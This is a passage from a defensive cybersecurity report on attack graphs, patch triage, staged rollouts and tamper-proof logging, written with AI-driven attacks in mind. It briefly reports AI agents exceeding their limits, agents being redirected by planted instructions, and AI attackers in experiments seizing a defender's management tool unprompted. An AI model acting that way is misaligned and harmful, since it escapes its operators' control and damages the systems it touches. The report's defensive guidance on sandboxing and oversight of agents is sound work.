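Even a small network can have too many paths to fix one by one. Twenty machines in four layers of five, each able to reach every machine in the next layer, give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 routes from the first layer to the last. If all 625 pass through one account to reach the database, that account is a choke point, and removing its access to the database closes them all. On a larger graph, software can calculate the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no route. The defender should also weight each arrow by how much disruption its removal would cause, because the smallest set may include a connection that the business uses every minute.

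### A worked example

A hypothetical bank has two known entry points. Entry A is a remote-access page that asks only for a password, and an intruder gets through it with probability 0.5. Entry B is a supplier's maintenance connection, which an intruder gets through with probability 0.2. Both lead to an administration server that staff use to manage other machines. Once inside, an intruder takes over that server with probability 0.4, and from there reaches the payments database with probability 0.3.

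An intruder who tries both entries fails at both with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and so gets in with probability 0.6. The two remaining steps both succeed with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so one complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072. For twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.928²⁰, or about 78%.

| What the bank changes | One attempt | Twenty attempts |
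|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% | 78% |
| Fixes entry B only | 6.0% | 71% |
| Fixes entry A only | 2.4% | 38% |
| Removes the server's access to the database | 0% on the mapped paths | 0% on the mapped paths |

Fixing entry A reduces the chance that a single attempt succeeds by two-thirds, but the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds by only about half, so the fix helps less against an attacker who can easily retry. Removing the server's access to the database closes both mapped paths. It would also close any other path to the database through that server, including any the bank had not found.

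Administrators still have to maintain the database. The bank could let them reach it only from a dedicated workstation with no email or web browsing, but the map would then need a new arrow from that workstation to the database.

Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, instead assume that the attacker picks the single best path, and measure risk by that path's chance of success. Here the best path is through entry A, with a 0.5 × 0.12 = 6% chance. Fixing entry B therefore doesn't lower the measured risk while entry A stays open.

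#### Why the real figures could be very different

The 78% depends heavily on the attempts being independent. A security setting on the administration server that blocks the intruder's method once will probably block it all twenty times. In the extreme case where all the attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of success stays at 7.2%. The chance could also exceed 78% if an AI agent learns from each failure.

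The two entries may not be independent either. If one stolen password opens both, entry B adds nothing, and the chance of getting in is 0.5 instead of 0.6. The later probability of 0.3 has to apply to intruders who already control the administration server. They are likely to be more skilled than average or to have an administrator's login, so an estimate based on the average intruder would be too low.

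Defenders have to estimate these probabilities. Malacaria and Zhang accept that no one can observe the true effectiveness of a security control, and they treat their best solution as best only within the model. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing fixes than for predicting a breach. A defender can change the estimates and see whether the ranking of the fixes changes. In this example, removing the server's access ranks first whatever the numbers are.

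The zero in the table covers only the paths on the map. If the bank has missed one route that works 1% of the time, twenty independent attempts at it would still have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. Maps normally miss some routes, and the models that solved Zero Energy did so without using a planned route. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much one survey can miss. In that study, ten paid professionals tested a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities, but no individual found more than 13, and most of the vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people.

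### Four ways to remove an arrow

Taking a system off the internet removes the direct path by which outsiders reach it. NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's cyber security agency, calls this one of the most effective ways to reduce the number of exploits aimed at an organisation. It gives priority to administrators' login pages, old systems and operational technology. For example, the bank could limit its remote-access page to company laptops that have already been authenticated. The public website has to stay online, so the bank should concentrate on the paths that lead from it to the internal network.

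Segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks all traffic between them except listed connections. It can delete thousands of arrows at once, including ones nobody had noticed. In the worked example, the bank could put the payments database in a zone that accepts connections only from the payments application and the dedicated workstation. An intruder on the administration server could then not connect to the database from there, even with the right password.

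Some experimental evidence suggests that a network's layout can help protect it. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker against an AI defender in twenty runs, ten on a simulated company network and ten on a simulated military one. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender had a 30-minute head start. The attacker broke into the company network in all ten runs, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. On the military network, every run ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

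Barriers mostly delay attackers, though. In earlier work that Balassone and colleagues cite, an AI attacker facing no defender needed about 4 hours to take over a company network completely and about 48 hours for a military one that spanned two organisations. The networks also differed in ways other than segmentation, so segmentation may explain only part of the gap. The newest models would probably be faster on both.

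Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its job requires. The *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* from Singapore's cyber security agency (CSA) tells organisations to remove unnecessary rights and close dormant accounts, and to apply the same rule to accounts that programs use. FS-ISAC adds that administrators should have separate accounts for administrative and everyday work, with time limits on the administrative ones. If a database administrator has full rights for only one hour a week, the attack path that depends on those rights is closed for the other 167. An intruder could wait for that hour, but would have to stay hidden until then.

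A strong login check, such as a physical security key in addition to a password, makes an arrow harder to use but doesn't delete it. If it reduced the chance of taking over the administration server from 0.4 to 0.04, a single attempt on the database would succeed 0.72% of the time, and at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 13% of the time. Login checks matter a great deal because intruders often move between systems by logging in. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers and defenders in simulated networks and found that every successful move from one system to another relied on credentials.

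But a login check does little once somebody has logged in. An intruder who controls the administrator's computer may be able to use the open session, which is how an identity snowball grows. Programs cannot tap a security key, so for their accounts the bank has to rely more on narrow rights and on rules about which machines may use those accounts.

Security and management tools deserve particular attention because they can often run commands on every machine in the network. In 8 of the 10 runs on the company network, Balassone and colleagues' attackers took over the defender's tool for managing machines and used it to issue commands, though no instruction had suggested this. A defender who leaves such tools off the map because they are meant for protection may miss the network's largest choke point.

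After each change, staff should collect the access data again, redraw the graph and try the old path. They should also check that payments, backups and emergency access still work, since colleagues who lose access they need will ask for it back, often in a hurry and with broader permissions than they had before. A yearly exercise will miss arrows that a new supplier or a rushed migration adds between reviews.

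### What AI adds for the defender

Skilled testers have found attack paths for decades, but their time is expensive, so many organisations hire them only occasionally. An AI agent can read code, permissions and network settings, suggest how weaknesses might connect, and test those connections in a copy of the network. It can repeat the work a week later for little more than the price of the tokens.

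#### The UK government's month of code scanning

In 2026, nine UK government organisations spent a month using leading AI models to look for vulnerabilities in their own public code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that they made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens. The most serious vulnerabilities would have let outsiders bypass a login, see private data or run their own code on government systems. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

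That comes to about £32 a finding, but the figure leaves out the cost of the staff who met every week to run the scans and check the results. Some findings were already known and covered by other protections. The centre does not say how many were new or critical, so the trial shows that scanning is cheap but not how much safer it made the organisations.

Teams built their own methods. One team passed each set of code through six AI agents in turn, each checking and challenging the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent lowered a finding's rating after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked every line and dealt with the false alarms. Another team ran conventional scanners first and gave their output to a model as leads. Other agents then investigated how individual findings might combine into attack paths, the step closest to drawing an attack graph.

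One finding shows why mapping these connections matters. An outsider could comment on a public code project that supported an important government service, and the comment would trigger an automated job that ran the outsider's code on the machine handling the job. The project's protections against unknown contributors covered proposed code changes but not comments. From that machine, an attacker might have been able to take the job's passwords and tokens and use them to interfere with the project. Nobody had mapped the automated job as a link between the comment box and the machine.

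The centre concluded that how teams organised the work mattered more than which model they used, and that agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. The trial covered only public code. A second phase will include private systems, and those results should be more informative about whole networks.

#### AISI's test of its own cloud systems

AISI has tried something closer to full path mapping. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, its staff spent two weeks using an AI agent to attack a separate copy of the institute's research platform, which had the same defences as the real one but no real data. The agent started with an ordinary researcher's access, and its goals included reaching other researchers' data.

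One model found a five-step path that let an ordinary user get into other people's work without those people doing anything. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost under £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They fixed the underlying mistake, which had also affected the live platform.

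Asking a model to review the source code was the easiest method for AISI to start, but it needed the most human time. It produced the most "high" and "critical" reports, many of them exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Some described deliberate design choices, and others overlooked protections elsewhere in the code. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports. Letting an agent try its ideas in a copy of the system gave more conclusive results, because there is much less to argue about when a path works there.

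Lin and colleagues' university trial supports the same conclusion. Their agent, ARTEMIS, submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, and outscored nine of the ten professionals. A version using a different model also submitted 11, but only 6 were valid. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester. These were 2025 models, so the results probably understate what an agent can find now. The agents produced more false alarms than the people and had trouble with programs that need a mouse and a screen.

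The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends that organisations starting from nothing begin with the systems outsiders can reach and use both AI and people to verify the results, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

#### Letting a model choose what to cut

AI is less dependable at deciding which arrows to remove. Malacaria and Zhang gave four models seven attack graphs and a limited budget for security controls, then compared the models' choices with those of an exact mathematical method. The models came close to the best possible answer on the four simpler graphs but fell clearly short on the more complex ones, the largest of which had 30 points and 44 paths.

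The models were worse at judging plans than at making them. For the smallest graph, their ratings had a correlation of −0.87 with the calculated risk, where −1 would be perfect agreement. For the largest graph, the correlation was only −0.27. Calling a poor plan "optimal" raised its rating a lot. In one version of the test, all the models favoured a plan built around a well-known protection for payment cards, although other plans covered that graph's paths better.

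Newer models may do better, but there is little reason to rely on them for this step, because the exact method can typically solve a graph with 20,000 points in under four minutes. It makes sense for the AI to find and test arrows, for ordinary software to calculate the cuts, and for people who know the business to decide which cuts are acceptable.

### Protecting the map and limiting the agent

A finished attack graph shows how to reach the organisation's most valuable systems. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* notes that both real attackers and administrators use graphs of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts in many company networks. An intruder who steals the defender's graph avoids the time and detectable activity needed to make one. The graph should therefore be on the short list of assets that must not be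 compromised, and few people should be able to read all of it. Old versions need protection too, because some of the paths in them may still be open.

Using an outside company's model may mean sending that company part of the network map. NCSC-NZ warns that a hosted service could receive source code and other sensitive information, and that organisations need to first check their legal and contractual obligations. The UK trial largely avoided this problem by using code that was already public, but a bank mapping its internal network can't do that. The bank could negotiate how long the AI company keeps the data, or run an open-weight model on its own computers and accept somewhat weaker results.

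The agent itself is a risk. It reads files and web pages that an intruder may have written, which could contain instructions meant to redirect it. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing security, found that recent tools remain largely vulnerable to several kinds of attack. An agent can also exceed its intended limits without outside interference, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

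Drawing the graph mostly requires permission to read settings, so the mapping agent should not be able to change them. FS-ISAC goes further and says the model should never hold credentials or act directly. Ordinary software should check each request, carry out the approved ones and keep a record, and a person should approve anything destructive or financial. A hijacked model could still send a harmful request, but it would have no credentials for an attacker to steal and could not carry out a request that had been refused.

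The NCSC published interim advice on AI agents after several incidents in which agents took actions nobody had approved. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that an agent should always run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that controls what it can reach. Network access should be off by default and allowed only where the task needs it. Each agent should have its own identity and credentials that expire as soon as is practical. Its instructions should specify when to stop and ask for approval, but the NCSC warns against relying on instructions alone, since an agent may find a weakness in the sandbox.

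Organisations should test attack paths in a copy of the network wherever possible, as AISI does. Some systems have no accurate copy, and a test on live equipment can interrupt a service even when the agent works as intended. During the university trial, one of Lin's colleagues watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. The NCSC suggests starting with office hours, when more people are around, and moving to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved reliable. It also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its link to the model as well as stopping the program. A bank should test these shutdown steps before the agent's first run.

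## Patching faster without causing outages

Cutting access closes many attack paths, but a bank cannot disconnect its public website or payment app whenever someone finds a flaw in the software. It has to install patches quickly, because attackers often begin using a flaw within days of the patch's release, or even earlier. But any patch can break a working system, so patching faster lowers the risk of an intrusion but raises the risk of an outage.

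### The race between patch and exploit

A patch changes the code where the flaw was, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where to look. If the new version checks the length of a message before storing it, the old one probably did not, and an attacker knows to try a message that is too long. The software's maker can keep its announcement vague but cannot hide the change from people who have the update. Comparing the versions takes skill and patience when only the machine code is available, but an AI model can now do much of it quickly and cheaply. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an order to US civilian government agencies, warns that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders even less time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes.

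On a Tuesday in June 2026, the software company Ivanti patched a flaw in Sentry, a gateway for mobile devices. Attacks started that Thursday, hours after a detailed technical write-up appeared (Cimpanu, 2026, *In the age of AI, CISA changes federal patching rules*). Companies that had scheduled the update for the weekend were still vulnerable when the attacks began.

Attacks on PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, began before the patch was released. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, which stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, built working exploits from two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. The largest hosting companies received fixes privately before the public release on 21 October.

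Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first recorded exploitation attempts came on 17 October, four days before that release, and that mass activity began shortly after the release. Whittaker nevertheless reports no initial wave of mass break-ins, and credits the early fixes and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. Both accounts can be true if most of the attempts failed.

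The 2024 decision to leave the bugs unpatched was reasonable at the time. Security teams make similar decisions every week, and they usually record "not exploitable" as if that were permanent. But whether a flaw is exploitable depends on what attackers can do, so teams should date these decisions and revisit them when stronger AI models appear.

### How far behind organisations are

The number of flaws is growing faster than organisations can fix them. Counts from the tracker CVE.ICU average about 308 new CVEs a day in 2026, up to mid-November, compared with 132 a day in 2025. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites figures from the telecommunications company Verizon showing that the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier, while the time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43.

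The 2026 edition of Verizon's widely used annual study of data breaches found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. The share that began with abused credentials fell from 22% to 13%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that this was the first edition in the study's 19-year history in which stolen credentials were not the most common way in.

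These figures cover only how intruders first got in, so the fall in credential abuse is no reason to relax login checks inside the network.

Verizon also looked at flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, CISA's public list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. If they had fixed the same number of flaws while the total rose by half, the share fixed would have fallen to about 25% (38% divided by 1.5). The two measures cover somewhat different sets of flaws, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the problem is more a lack of capacity than neglect.

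AI probably explains little of this so far. The incidents Verizon studied ran from November 2024 to October 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the change more to organisations' growing inability to keep up with patching than to AI-assisted exploitation, though they expect new models to make matters worse.

### Deciding what to fix first

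An organisation that cannot fix every flaw has to sort them by urgency, which security teams call triage, and to do that it must first know what software it runs. On the day of the PHP release, some operators spent their time working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had installed (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Updating a familiar product is not always enough, since updates to WordPress, a popular website system written in PHP, did not fix PHP itself (Cross, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

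With an inventory, a team can ask five questions about each flaw:

1. **Can an outsider reach the affected system?** A flaw on a public server is open to anyone on the internet. One on an internal server needs a foothold first.
2. **Is anybody exploiting it?** The KEV catalogue is the usual place to check. CISA can only list attacks that someone has noticed, so a flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of safety.
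3. **Can an attacker automate every step?** If so, one attacker can try it on thousands of organisations.
4. **How much control does it give?** Reading a few files is less serious than running any command on the machine.
5. **Where does the system sit on the attack graph?** A flaw at a choke point deserves a faster fix than the same flaw on a machine that leads nowhere.

The invented bank's web server flaw was rated medium. Suppose the bank also has a flaw rated 9.8 on a test machine in a sealed-off laboratory. A team that sorts flaws by score would fix the test machine first. A team that uses the five questions would start with the web server, because outsiders can reach it, an attacker could automate the whole step, and the flaw exposes a password that leads towards the payments database.

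The same thing happens with real products. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, lists a hard-coded password in Cisco's Secure Firewall Management Center with a score of just 5.3. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 29 July 2026. The product controls a company's firewalls, so an intruder may gain more from the flaw than the score suggests.

Severity scores fail for chained flaws because they rate each flaw on its own, and the attack steps that come before and after a flaw differ between networks. The scores are still useful for deciding which of two flaws in the same position to patch first.

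### CISA's new deadlines

CISA's directive, issued on 10 June 2026, sorts vulnerabilities using the first four of these questions. CISA publishes answers to the questions about exploitation, automation and control for every CVE, so agencies only have to work out whether their own systems are exposed. The four yes-or-no answers give 16 combinations, each with a deadline. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), by Tenable, which sells vulnerability-scanning software, describes five levels of urgency. The table gives one example of each.

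| Exposed to the internet? | Known to be exploited? | Fully automatable? | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next scheduled major upgrade |

Tenable has given two different accounts of whether the top level also covers systems that outsiders cannot reach, so a company copying the scheme should take the remaining combinations from CISA's table.

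The previous rule gave agencies 14 days to fix nearly every recent flaw in the KEV catalogue and let none of these flaws wait indefinitely. The new rule lets agencies postpone most of the work. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

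At one per cent, an agency with 100,000 unpatched flaws across its machines would still have 1,000 to fix within three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. CyberScoop quotes him as "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today.

#### Checking for intruders as well as patching

A patch keeps out the next intruder but does nothing about one who has already used the flaw. For the most urgent group, agencies therefore have to examine the system for signs of a break-in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the accompanying guidance, which counts the hours from the moment CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue:

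- **Within 2 hours:** Decide whether the flaw needs the fastest treatment. If it does, call in the response team and set up communications that do not rely on systems an intruder may control.
- **2 to 24 hours:** Collect evidence, starting with whatever is in the machine's memory, and then install the patch.
- **24 to 48 hours:** Look for unauthorised access and lateral movement.
- **48 to 72 hours:** Write up what happened and what to do next.

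Collecting evidence before patching matters because many patches need a restart, which erases the system's memory and any trace of an intruder in it. A team that rushes to patch can easily destroy the only evidence of a break-in.

#### Where the directive falls short for a bank

CISA's four questions leave out the attack path. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes an example from August 2026, a 2015 flaw in a Linux component that manages user accounts. It went onto the list with a two-week deadline because only an attacker already on the machine can use it. Two weeks is sensible for most machines, but a bank should set a shorter deadline for an administration server two steps from the payments database, because an intruder with a foothold there would look for this kind of flaw.

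CISA can also be late to set a deadline. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that on 27 October 2026, CISA gave agencies until Thursday of that week to deal with the two PHP flaws. That was eight days after the public patch and twelve days after the first recorded attempt. Cross gives both flaws a score of 9.2. A bank that waited for the official deadline would have given attackers more than a week to exploit a flaw that affected most of the web.

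#### Changes since June

The deadlines appear unchanged, although CISA plans to update the guidance on a rolling basis, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Agencies must start meeting the deadlines on 7 December 2026.

Cloud companies that serve the government face the same date. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies them, had planned to make its own stricter rules compulsory in June 2027 but brought the date forward by six months. Companies that are not ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP tells cloud companies to treat the deadlines as maximums and to assume that an attacker can automate any exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary.

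### What FS-ISAC tells banks

CISA's directive does not bind banks, so the financial sector's own advice, from FS-ISAC, is more relevant to them. In April 2026, FS-ISAC told firms to fix flaws in "days, not weeks". It later changed this to hours or days, depending on exposure and risk, because AI had progressed faster than many organisations could adapt. It also now advises firms to keep software no more than one major version behind, down from two in April.

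FS-ISAC wants firms to start by patching systems that outsiders can reach, then patch internal ones, and to automate testing, approval and installation where they can. These steps take up much of the time in a bank, where a patch may take minutes to install but committee approval may take two weeks. Clearing the backlog should come before non-critical upgrades and product launches.

CISA uses known exploitation to decide which flaws can wait, whereas FS-ISAC tells firms to assume that attackers are exploiting every flaw or soon will be. If a bank accepts that assumption and FedRAMP's assumption about automation, the answer to two of CISA's four questions is always "yes", which leaves only four of the 16 combinations. The bank then has to sort its flaws by exposure, how much control they give an attacker and their place on the attack graph. AI is likely to lead every defender to sort flaws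 this way, because better models let attackers exploit more flaws and automate more attacks but do not change which machines a bank has connected to the internet.

FS-ISAC also recommends waiting before adopting new open-source software, so that others have time to find problems in it. A bank can follow this advice and still patch quickly if it waits a few weeks to adopt new components but applies security fixes to those already in use without that delay.

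### What haste costs

Suppose a telecommunications operator has to patch 60 flaws a year in its exposed systems, and a working exploit appears one day after each patch is released. Patching in three days instead of 14 cuts the time each flaw is open to attack from 13 days to two, but the rushed testing raises the chance that a change fails from 0.5% to 2%.

| | Patch in 14 days | Patch in 3 days |
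|---|---|---|
| Days open to attack, per flaw | 13 | 2 |
| Flaw-days exposed in a year | 780 | 120 |
| Chance that a change fails | 0.5% | 2% |
| Failed changes in a year | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Faster patching removes 660 flaw-days of exposure but adds 0.9 failed changes. It is worthwhile if 660 × p × B is greater than 0.9 × F, where p is the chance that one exposed flaw-day leads to a breach, B is the cost of a breach and F is the cost of a failed change.

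If a breach costs 100 times as much as a failed change, patching faster is worthwhile as long as p is above about 1 in 73,000. On the 14-day schedule, that is about a 1.1% chance per year of a breach through one of these flaws. Most operators would probably put their risk higher. If a breach costs only ten times as much, the threshold rises to about 11% per year, and the case for patching faster is much less clear. The ten-times ratio may apply to a router that carries emergency calls, because a failed change there is itself a serious incident.

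The operator can rush only the most dangerous of the 60 patches. Suppose triage picks out six flaws that account for 80% of the danger, and the operator patches those in three days and the other 54 in 14. Failed changes come to 6 × 0.02 + 54 × 0.005 = 0.39 a year, only 0.09 more than if it patched all 60 in 14 days. The operator still gets 80% of the protection it would have gained by rushing all 60. If the triage is no better than chance, however, the six flaws account for only 10% of the danger on average, and the operator gets only 10% of the protection.

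#### The CrowdStrike outage and November 2026

A count of failed changes doesn't show how large each failure was. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its software on customers' Windows machines, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already loaded it could not restart normally, and staff had to repair them by hand.

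The file defined which suspicious behaviour the security software should look for, and did not patch a vulnerability. CrowdStrike sent such files to everyone at once so that customers could detect new attacks quickly. Many customers had set the software to stay on an older, proven version, but that setting did not apply to these files. A bank could therefore have had a careful policy on updates and still had its machines crash. After the outage, CrowdStrike said it would release such files in stages and give customers more control over them.

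More recently, the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. It was one of several outages between 11 and 17 November 2026. Others hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase and Apple, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI. One agency's outage does not establish how often rushed patching causes outages, but it suggests that the higher failure rate in the example is a realistic worry.

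### Rolling out a patch in stages

Operators usually limit the damage from a bad patch by installing it on a few machines first. An operator with 10,000 similar machines might patch 100, wait two hours, patch another 1,000, wait six hours and then patch the rest. If the patch crashes machines as the CrowdStrike file did, the operator loses the first 100 and stops.

In the earlier example, the operator had 1.2 failed changes a year when it patched in three days. If the first stage catches three-quarters of them, only 0.3 a year reach the whole network, the same as when it patched slowly. The rollout can still finish within a day or two. Staging will miss faults that take time to appear, such as a program that slowly runs out of memory or fails only when the bank closes its books at month-end.

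The first group should include at least one machine of each important type, since a test on office laptops doesn't show whether a patch will break a payments server. If a service runs on two servers, staff can patch one first while the other carries the traffic. They should avoid patching a main system and its backup in the same hour, because a bad patch could disable both.

Staff also need a tested way to go back to the old version. Doing so reopens the flaw, so they should decide beforehand how they would protect the system.

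After the last stage, somebody has to check that the patch is installed and works. Machines that were switched off may have missed it, and a program may keep running the old code until it restarts. The patch itself may be incomplete. The SANS Institute's list includes a flaw in N-central, a product for managing other companies' computers, that exists because the patch for an earlier flaw did not fully fix it. Attackers have exploited this second flaw too.

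### Whether any deadline is fast enough

Some defenders object to patching deadlines. They argue that if attackers exploit a flaw within hours, or before the patch exists, a bank that patches in three days is too late and would do better to spend the money on making its systems harder to attack. The PHP flaw fits this objection, because the first attempts to exploit it came four days before the patch. A bank that installed the patch the same day had already been exposed for four days, one that took three days had been exposed for seven, and one that took 14 had been exposed for 18.

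How much those differences matter depends on how quickly attackers reach a particular target. If each exposed day brings a 5% chance of a break-in, the total chance is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%, over 13 days and about 10% over two, so faster patching prevents most of the break-ins. But if attackers use AI agents to try the exploit on every exposed system as soon as they have it, the daily chance could be 90%. The total would then be 99% over two days and almost 100% over 13, so the three-day deadline would prevent very few break-ins.

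Verizon's figures suggest that most organisations are still closer to the first case. Repairs typically take 43 days and only a quarter of known exploited flaws are fully fixed, so attackers have plenty of old flaws to choose from. A company that cuts its repair time to three days removes most of them. But those figures are from 2025, and the second case is already plausible for the few flaws that give total control of an exposed system and are easy to automate. AI agents will probably make it more common.

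Hardening lowers the daily chance, and it works before a patch exists. In the ExploitGym tests, standard defences stopped at least 70% of the two best models' exploits. If the same defences cut a 5% daily chance to 1.5%, the risk over 13 days would fall from 49% to about 18%. Patching in three days without these defences would reduce the risk further, to 10%, and doing both would reduce it to about 3%.

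The objection is therefore correct about the most dangerous flaws, but it does not justify patching slowly. An organisation with little money should first take systems off the internet that do not need to be there, since that helps against every flaw at once, and then focus on patching the rest quickly.

### Shielding a system until the patch is in

A bank can often protect a system for a few days without patching it. It can switch off the vulnerable feature, limit who can connect, or add a web application firewall, which inspects incoming requests and blocks those that look like the attack. It can also take the system offline. During the PHP emergency, the Dutch national cyber security centre took down its website as a precaution, according to Cross. This option suits an information site, which can be offline for a day without much harm, better than a payment service.

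Shielding is the only option when no patch exists. Cimpanu reports that in May 2026 Microsoft disclosed attacks on a zero-day in its Exchange email server and published a temporary protection, but did not release the full patch until 9 June.

CISA gives agencies more time to patch a system if they disconnect it, and FedRAMP lets cloud companies leave a flaw in place if they have made it unreachable from the internet or impossible to exploit automatically. FS-ISAC is more cautious, telling firms to end long-standing exceptions where a patch exists and not to assume that other protections are enough.

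Each position makes sense for a different kind of shield. Disconnecting a system removes the attack path from the internet, whatever the exploit. A firewall rule matches only certain forms of the attack, and an AI agent can keep rewording its requests until one gets through, so such rules are good for days, not months. Each shield should have an expiry date and an owner who has to ask for an extension. Otherwise, a measure meant for one weekend can still be in place two years later, when nobody remembers what it was for.

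### Systems without a patch

Some systems will never receive a patch. The October release of PHP covered four versions, 8.2 to 8.5, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions. Their owners may have to upgrade before they can install the patch, which can break websites that depend on the old version's behaviour. Owners who had upgraded earlier, when no patch was urgent, could have installed this one in minutes.

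FS-ISAC advises replacing anything its maker no longer supports. That advice is right for a web server, but replacing a bank's central ledger or a turbine controller can take years. Even when a patch exists, a power company may have to leave the flaw open until the next planned shutdown.

In the meantime, the owner can treat the flaw as permanent and work on closing the attack paths to and from the system. The system should have no connection to the internet, and only one well-guarded machine should be able to reach it. That machine needs fast patching because the flawed system now depends on it for protection. Staff can disable functions the plant does not use and keep a spare controller for testing patches before the shutdown. They should also write down when the system will be replaced and who is paying for it. If nobody can name a date, the board should know that it has accepted the risk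 permanently.

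## Detecting an intruder that hides its traces

Some intruders will get in through a flaw that has no patch or a path missing from the map, so a bank also has to detect them once they are inside. Most intruders try to hide, and avoiding detection was the most common tactic among the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. They hide in three broad ways, each with its own countermeasure.

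| What the intruder does | Why it works | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Alters records | Investigators rely on logs, the records that machines keep of logins, commands and connections | Copy every log entry at once to a separate system |
| Disables security tools | A tool that has stopped working raises no alarms | Treat a tool's silence as an alarm, and let only a separate group of administrators switch it off |
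| Blends in with normal use | Monitoring staff see an ordinary login or a routine task | Compare the activity with what the account normally does, link weak signs together, and plant decoys |

### Keeping a record the intruder cannot change

An intruder who takes over an administrator's account can usually edit or delete the logs on that machine. Each machine should therefore send a copy of every log entry to a separate log server as soon as it writes the entry. The log server needs its own administrators and login system. Other machines should be able to add entries to it but not change or delete them, and even the server's own staff should be unable to delete an entry before a set date.

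A machine has to send out copies of its logs immediately. If it sends them once an hour, an intruder has up to an hour to erase the evidence of the break-in, but if it sends them within a second, the evidence is probably out of reach before the intruder has full control. The machine should also number its entries so that a missing one leaves a gap in the sequence. If a payments server that normally sends 500 entries a minute suddenly sends none, that should also raise an alarm.

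Someone could still tamper with the log server, but a hash chain helps to reveal this. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and any change to the data produces a different one. The server calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash, so anyone who alters entry 500 has to recalculate every hash from there onwards. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) used hash-chained logs for an experiment with decoys, but acknowledges that someone able to replace all the evidence could rebuild the chain. A bank can guard against this by regularly storing the latest hash somewhere else.

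An intruder who controls a machine can make it send false log entries, but the entries it already sent survive. Network equipment also keeps its own record of connections, which investigators can compare with the machine's entries. Logs have to go back to the start of the intrusion. Attackers spent months inside the large Polish heat and power plant, and a company that deletes its logs after 90 days might never learn how such an intruder got in.

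Few people should be able to read the logs, because the logs describe the network. In one of Balassone and colleagues' runs, the AI attacker searched more than 48,000 alerts in the defender's monitoring system for account names.

### Why signatures miss new tools

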